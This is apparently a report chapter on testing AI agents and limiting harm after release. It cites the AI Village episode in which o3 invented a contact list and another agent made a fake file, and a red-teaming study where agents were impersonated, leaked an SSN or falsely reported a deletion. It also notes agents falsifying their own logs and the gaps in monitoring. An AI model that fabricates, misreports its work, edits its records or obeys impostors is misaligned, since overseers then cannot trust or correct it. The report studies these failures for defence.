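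Safety tests do not always need to meet this standard. To discover that an agent's retries can overload a booking site, a tester needs many copies of the agent and a site with limited capacity, but the agents do not have to form a society. The definition also excludes agents that meet on the open internet without shared rules, where developers have the least control over what their agents encounter.

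### Testing the assembled system

Companies that connect several agents can test them together. In a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues advise companies to assemble all the agents in a sandbox, with the same configuration and infrastructure they will have in use, and let them interact over many rounds. The company should start with a few agents and a limited set of actions, then add more as it gains confidence in its controls. It should also introduce faults on purpose, for example by delaying a reply, corrupting an intermediate result or making one agent unavailable, and measure whether the system contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse.

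An example from mid-2025 shows why tests need many rounds. Four agents in the AI Village, an experiment in which each agent has its own computer, e-mail and memory, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that found the file then treated the list as real. The agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. A test that ended after an hour might have recorded one false statement and an empty file but missed the long search that followed.

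Reid and colleagues cite research in which models leaked private information in roughly 40 per cent of tests that involved summarising meetings, despite instructions to protect it. They also cite work showing that models become worse at withholding information as an interaction gets longer, so a test with one question and one answer underestimates the risk.

The work of testing grows quickly with the number of agents, since ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. Testers also have to repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and the agents may adapt to one another during a run. Most tests simplify these conditions, which leaves what Reid and colleagues call a wide "validity gap" between the tested system and the one in use.

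The advice assumes that one organisation controls every agent. If several organisations share a platform, none of them can put the others' agents in its own sandbox or see how they work. Reid and colleagues recommend that the platform's rules require joint tests in a shared environment. Where that is impossible, a company can test with plausible versions of the other agents that it builds itself, but the results depend on its guesses about them.

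Joint tests may also be hard to arrange when the agents have opposing interests. A buyer who could rehearse 1,000 times against a seller's negotiating agent might learn the lowest price the agent will accept, so the seller has a reason to keep its real agent out of the test or enter a different version. On the open internet, a company may not know which other agents its agent will meet.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

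Simulations mostly explore problems that their designers have thought of. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for other problems by inviting 20 AI researchers to try to break six agents over two weeks in February 2026. The agents had email, chat channels, lasting memory and control of their own computers. All six ran on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and the researchers usually approached it as strangers.

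The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, along with other serious failures. These were among the most informative:

- An agent called Ash agreed to keep a stranger's secret but had no tool for deleting the e-mail that mentioned it. With the stranger's approval, Ash wiped its own e-mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the online mailbox.
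- Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number that appeared in an e-mail, but when the stranger asked for the e-mail's contents, it sent them with the number included.
- An attacker took the owner's display name. Ash detected this in their existing channel because the account's ID had not changed, but accepted the false name in a new private channel. The attacker then got Ash to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access.
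- A stranger disabled an owner's e-mail server by sending a little over ten messages with attachments of about 10 megabytes each.

Many benchmarks would miss these failures because they don't test agents with a second chat channel, a missing tool or a storage limit. Testers also need to inspect the system itself, because a grader who relied on Ash's report would have wrongly recorded the deletion as a success.

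Other attacks failed. Agents did not follow instructions hidden in encoded text or in an image, and they refused to forge an e-mail's sender or alter a bank account number in stored messages. One agent warned another that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both, and the second became more cautious. So contact between agents can improve safety as well as spread mistakes.

Some of these successes were fragile. When a researcher claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, two agents immediately rejected the claim. When challenged, they asked the owner's chat account for confirmation and treated its reply as proof, though an impostor in control of that account would have given the same reply. Several researchers also failed to impersonate the owner before one found a method that worked.

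Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate a failure rate, and their exercise cannot provide one because they did not record every failed attempt. People also prompted most of the agents' actions, so the results show more about how agents respond to strangers than about what they do when left alone.

Shapira and colleagues tested an unusually weak set-up. They acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which say that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to the agents' chat channels. A carefully configured agent might have resisted more attacks. But customers also ignore such advice. Many Claude Code users, for example, set broad permission rules. A developer therefore needs to know how its agents behave when customers don't follow its recommendations.

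The method takes a lot of researchers' time. Twenty researchers working full time for two weeks would put in 200 working days, though these participants probably spent much less. It can also affect outsiders. The agents' computers were isolated, but Ash could send e-mail and post on Moltbook, where it published an account of its work that named six researchers without their consent. In a later experiment, an attacker posing as Ash's owner got it to send its whole mailing list a false accusation against a named person.

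These effects were much milder than those of the hacking evaluations that reached real companies in 2026, but they had a similar cause. Removing e-mail and public posting would have made the test safer but hidden some of the failures. Testers could keep real e-mail software and allow messages only to people who have agreed to take part, although they would then learn less about how strangers react.

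### A rule for widening the release

Staged release replaces simulated users with a small number of real ones. A developer might offer an agent to 1 per cent of its customers, examine the results and decide whether to extend it to 10 per cent. The developer should write down the rule for that decision beforehand, because people are tempted to find reasons not to count a failure once it has happened.

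Suppose the rule covers the first 3,000 tasks. With no serious failures, the developer widens the release. With one or two, it runs another 3,000 tasks with a group of the same size. With three or more, it withdraws the agent. If failures are independent, the first 3,000 tasks lead to these decisions:

| True failure rate | Widen | Repeat | Withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 43% | 2% |
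| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| 1 in 300 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

The rule nearly always stops the worst agent and rarely withdraws the best one, but it delays the best one almost half the time, so a company in a hurry will want to relax it. The rule also counts only failures that somebody notices, and the people harmed may not be customers or may not know whom to tell.

Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of evaluating an agent like an apprentice, who builds a record over time, because no assessor can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. They point out that the comparison is incomplete, since a company cannot discipline an AI system or hold it to account.

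A small release also misses harms that depend on how many copies of an agent run at once. In the earlier booking example, 100,000 copies overwhelmed a site that could handle 1,000 requests a second. A release to 1 per cent of users would involve 1,000 copies, which the site could serve in one second.

The spread of a harmful instruction can stay hidden for longer. Suppose, as before, that each affected agent contacts 200 others, each with a 1 per cent chance of following the instruction. If only a share s of those contacts use the new agent and the rest ignore the instruction, each affected agent causes 200 × 0.01 × s = 2s new cases on average. The number of new cases grows only when s is above one half, so releases to 1, 10 and 25 per cent of users could all look safe before an outbreak at the final step.

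A developer could still predict this outbreak by measuring the 1 per cent chance during an early stage and calculating what would happen at full scale. A staged release can therefore provide the numbers for simulating populations larger than the early stages can reach.

Slow harms, such as loss of skill, need longer stages. Consent is also a problem, because early customers can agree to a trial, but the people who receive their agents' messages usually have no say.

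### What nobody looked for, and what nobody could see

Some harms escape testing only because nobody thinks to look for them, even though the tests would take little effort. A tester can find the booking agent's retry rule in a single log, and can detect a preference for the first offer by reordering a few offers. The conditions behind the PocketOS deletion were also easy to set up. Live red teaming is the best of the four methods for coming up with such tests, since 20 people with different ideas will try combinations that one test designer would not.

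Developers could detect other harms before release, but only with large or long studies. They could compare 39,000 applicants from each group to find the recruitment agent's one-point gap, or follow workers for a year to measure their loss of skill. Whether such a study is worthwhile depends on how many people the agent will affect and how easily they could recover. A company would probably not delay an ordinary product for a year, but it could start the study on an earlier version and use the results for later ones.

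Some evidence cannot exist before release. Attackers will invent methods after studying the product, users will find new purposes for it, and other companies will build agents that respond to it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, it may compete with dozens for scarce places. The test was accurate when the company ran it, but releasing agents helped to change the market. The researchers recommend updating such tests regularly, so some testing has to happen after release.

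A developer can simulate future attackers and competitors, but it cannot check in advance which of its guesses about them are right. Other companies may also hide what their agents can do. Tests can prove that an agent has an ability by producing one example of it, but they cannot prove that the agent lacks an ability its owner wants to conceal.

Tests can reveal a weakness without giving developers a way to fix it. Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could probably fix, such as Ash's missing delete tool, from those that may require a different design, such as prompt injection.

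Developers can still protect against some events they cannot foresee by testing a fixed limit instead of predicting behaviour. If the harness allows at most three retries per booking, the agents can never send more than four requests for it, whatever their users, attackers or competitors do. A tester can check that limit in an afternoon. But this works only for harms that a developer can express as a number or a permission, and no such limit would stop a recruitment agent from slightly favouring one group over another.

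## What can detect and limit harm after release?

Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to win back customers she lost to a new bakery. On a Saturday afternoon, the agent sends 5,000 false complaints about the bakery under invented names: 3,000 to a delivery app, 1,500 to a review site and 500 to the city's food inspectors. The app suspends the bakery while staff investigate, and the baker loses a week of orders.

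A test before release would probably not have included this situation, so protecting the baker depends on what people can see and do once the agent is in use. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They did not call for immediate adoption, because they thought the effects on privacy and on the concentration of power needed more study. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) added other measures in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, including shared systems for reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions. They compare training a safer model to teaching people to drive, and these outside measures to traffic lights and speed cameras.

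### Stopping the complaints

An activity log records the owner's request, each tool call, and the text and time of every complaint. An investigator could use it to find out whether the owner asked for false complaints or just for more customers, which affects who should pay. But a log can prevent harm only if somebody reads it in time, and it is reliable only if the agent cannot edit it. Agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified small parts of their own records.

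An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's requests. Chan and colleagues (2025) propose identifying each instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, memory and tools, because two copies of the same product may behave differently. The developer or another party can then check the user's identity and link it to the agent, which the paper calls identity binding. The delivery app would see that 3,000 complaints under 3,000 names carried the same identifier, and could treat them as coming from one source without knowing the café owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it if the baker took legal action, much as a registry links a car's number plate to a person.

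Real-time monitoring could stop the agent partway. Suppose it sends one complaint every two seconds. If the developer's software automatically pauses any agent after 20 complaints about the same business, the baker faces 20 complaints. If it alerts an employee who takes half an hour to respond, the agent will have sent about 900. If nobody looks until Monday, the agent will have sent all 5,000, because that takes less than three hours. Even a prompt alert helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack and let the run continue.

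The company running the agent is better placed than the delivery app to notice the overall pattern, because it can see everything the agent sends, while the app sees only the complaints it receives. The company may not know whether the bakery's kitchen is dirty, but the food inspectors can find out by visiting.

Incident reports let these parties share what they know. The baker could alert the delivery app, which could alert the developer. The developer could then search its logs for other targets and warn the review site. This works only if people know where to send reports. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went to a public inbox.

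To stop the agent permanently, the developer would revoke its access. The developer would also have to stop any other agents it had started, but Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that no method existed for detecting when one agent had created another. Once the agent had stopped, the platforms could use its identifier to find and remove all the complaints. This would restore the bakery's listing, but someone would still have to pay compensation for the lost orders and the inspectors' time.

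An agent's actions may be impossible to undo if nobody has planned how to reverse them. When the Australian man's assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, it could not undo the change, according to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber intelligence agency. The notice recommends that a person approve and monitor an agent's actions, especially when they may affect other people. However, people tend to check less carefully as requests pile up.

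### What companies had built by late 2026

Companies had made the most progress on identifying agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests with a secret key, and websites can verify the signature with OpenAI's public key. The signature proves that a request came from OpenAI's product but does not identify the user, so the delivery app would still need OpenAI's help to find the café owner. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a signed record of what the user authorised the agent to buy.

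These systems cover only the agents whose makers adopt them, and some products instead imitate ordinary browser traffic.

Most monitoring happens within individual companies. Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before they run, and OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning, but a review site cannot use either system to check a suspicious complaint. Shared formats for recording agents' activity are still at an early stage. Ways to undo harm are the least developed and usually cover a single service, such as the 48-hour undo that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion.

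### What 63 public documents reveal

Shi and DiFranzo examined how well public documents describe the controls on agents. They reviewed 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They counted a control as clearly present only if a document explicitly described it in enough detail to show its role. For example, retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and a feedback form did not count as a way to contest an action unless the document also described how someone would review the complaint.

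| Control | Clearly present | Partly described | Unclear | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring or traces of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the control did not apply to one document. Many documents mentioned rollback or human review without explaining which effects someone could undo or when the review would happen. The only clear description of how to contest an action came from general work on AI design and did not concern a working agent.

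The audit did not measure controls that public documents omit, which may include good complaints processes. Researchers writing about tool use, for example, have little reason to discuss refunds. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and relied on one main coder without measuring whether a second would agree. The result therefore does not mean that only two in 63 agents have a recovery mechanism. But the purpose of research papers does not fully explain the gap, because the 17 documents that were not research papers showed the same pattern. Nine of them clearly described monitoring or traces, one described a way to contest an action, and none described recovery.

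Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can become a substitute for accountability. The café owner's agent might have a perfect log, but the baker cannot read it and may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential action a reference number. The baker could quote that number to have someone review the complaint, and would not need to see the rest of the owner's data.

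### Audits of systems in use

Someone also has to check whether the controls work. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that audits should continue throughout a system's use and point out that no single auditor can see everything. A company's own staff can inspect the model and its logs, while regulators and trusted outside firms usually get partial access. Independent researchers can only send requests and study the responses. Users have no technical access, but they may notice failures that did not appear in controlled tests.

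Auditors can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score indicated a similar risk in both groups. The two sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness.

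An audit of complaint-writing agents could raise a similar dispute. One auditor might count the false complaints that get through, while another counts the genuine complaints that the monitoring software blocks. Stricter software would let fewer false complaints through but block more genuine ones, so the developer and the auditor should agree before the audit how to weigh the two errors. They also need a quick way to correct problems, because retraining takes too long for a model that is already causing harm.

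### What the law requires

Several laws require companies to watch for incidents after release or report them.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties after release | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Track and report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
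| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers and organisations that use the systems | Keep logs, monitor the system and report serious incidents | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
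| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of advanced models | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. It gives them between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that 24 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the code, while Meta had refused. The code lists tools such as agent identifiers and incident monitoring as possible safeguards but does not require developers to adopt them.

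The 5,000 false complaints would probably not trigger any of these reporting duties. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. California's law mainly concerns deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers. A general-purpose office agent may also fall outside the EU's high-risk category, which largely depends on a system's intended use.

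With high reporting thresholds, regulators don't have to read about every mistaken e-mail, but they may also miss harms that are small in each case and common overall. If the same agent targeted 10,000 bakeries, each baker's loss might still be too small to report.

Compensation is uncertain too. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act does not give people a right to sue, although they can complain to a national authority or bring a claim under other laws. The baker might sue the café owner for false statements. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they would not help the baker. They compensate individuals for harms such as injury, damage to private property and lost data, but do not compensate businesses for lost sales.

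### Advice from five governments

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia and four allies) published non-binding joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a simpler solution, such as dropping an unnecessary process, would be safer than an agent.

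In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs look normal and the company takes longer to notice. Similarly, in the bakery case, if someone had hijacked the café owner's agent, its identifier would lead investigators to the wrong person.

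ITPro reports that the agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys. A company could then cut off one agent without shutting down the others, but this would not reveal who had taken control of it. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organisations to consider live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour, and ways to interrupt an agent.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a technical standard for Australian government bodies, calls for kill switches and for rollback to the last known safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such tools will always work for agents. An automatic kill switch needs a trigger specified in advance, and rollback needs a safe state to return to. In the bakery case, a developer could set a limit of 20 complaints, but only if it had thought of complaints as a risk. The delivery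 app could restore the bakery's listing, but it could not make customers forget the reviews.

### Can regulators watch agents in use?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators lack the means to detect and limit harm from AI agents after release. The AI Act relies heavily on what companies report before they put a system on the market, but an agent's risks can change whenever a customer gives it a new tool or task. Companies have to update their documents, but they can usually do this through periodic reports, which may contain little about how customers are currently using the agent.

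Responsibility is also divided, since one company may supply the model behind the café owner's agent, another the harness, and a third the e-mail tool. A company has to report a serious incident only when it can establish a causal link to its own model or system, and each of these companies might lack the information to do so. The maker of the e-mail tool may also fall outside the Act's main categories. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem" and suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information regulators already collect.

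The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and only some of them work on enforcement. METR, which evaluates a much narrower set of risks, had 30. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. Senior technical jobs at the AI Office paid the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute.

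These figures may have changed, and comparing staff numbers does not show how well a regulator works. European authorities also have the legal power to demand documents, inspect premises without warning and, under certain conditions, obtain source code. These powers are most useful once a regulator knows where to look, and the Australian government did not know this in the Medicare breach.

### The employee who saw the rats

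Better records and identifiers also make it easier to watch users. Suppose an employee at the bakery sees rats in the kitchen and asks an agent to send the inspectors an anonymous complaint. If every agent's actions can be traced to a named person, the employee may not complain. Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that identity binding could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment, and conclude that it may not suit every use of agents.

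An intermediary that holds the names reduces this risk but does not remove it, because someone could hack the intermediary or pressure it to reveal the names. A more limited approach would require identity binding only for large volumes. The inspectors could accept a few complaints from an unidentified agent and require a verified identity for more. That would protect the employee and still stop the café owner's agent early, provided it could not pose as thousands of separate agents.

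Logs raise similar concerns, since an agent's records may contain private messages, passwords and details about people who never used it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving people only the records they need and deleting records after a set period. The baker, for example, needs to see the complaints about the bakery but not the rest of the café owner's mailbox. Deleting records early protects privacy but can destroy evidence. OpenAI found the Medicare breach eight weeks after it happened, so it would have missed the breach if it had deleted the records after a month.

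### Agents that nobody can see

The café owner could avoid a developer's monitoring by running an openly available model on her own computer. No company would then see all the agent's requests, and she could leave out the identifier. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that companies renting out computing power could help oversee large operations of this kind, but she may not need to rent any to send 5,000 complaints.

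Platforms can limit agents that lack identifiers, much as browsers warn users about websites without a secure connection. This gives developers a reason to adopt identifiers, but it works only if a platform can distinguish an unidentified agent from a person. Otherwise, the platform has to impose the same limits on everyone without a verified identity, including people such as the employee who saw the rats.

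Spreading the complaints across more platforms would make them harder to detect. If the agent sent five complaints to each of 1,000 websites, no site would receive enough to look unusual. The sites' operators could detect the pattern only by sharing information, but a shared database of complaints would create new privacy risks and give considerable power to whoever controlled it.

Identifiers and monitoring are useful even if some people evade them. Number plates help the police find most drivers, although some drivers use false ones. Many harmful agents also have owners who are not trying to hide, such as the man who wanted a place in a gym class. The measures are therefore likely to help most with accidents and careless users, and least with determined criminals.

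### Does any of this reduce harm?

There is little evidence yet that controls limit harm after release. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish between controls that a company has documented, controls that researchers have seen operate, and controls that change the outcome. Their audit covers only documented controls. Anthropic's experiment with auto mode goes further, because the classifier blocked most of the planted commands, but none of those commands could do any real damage. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and harness could make attacks on infrastructure much rarer, but that was also in a test.

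Counting incidents before and after a measure takes effect can mislead. If a new law makes companies report more incidents, the number of reports may rise while harm falls. Companies that adopt identifiers early may also be more careful in other ways.

The delivery app could get better evidence by randomly choosing half of its restaurants, requiring identifiers from agents that complain about them, and comparing how many false complaints each half receives. If one complaint in 1,000 is normally false, the app would need about 47,000 complaints in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. It would need more if false complaints come in bursts, as they did at the bakery. Its staff would also have to find out which complaints were false.
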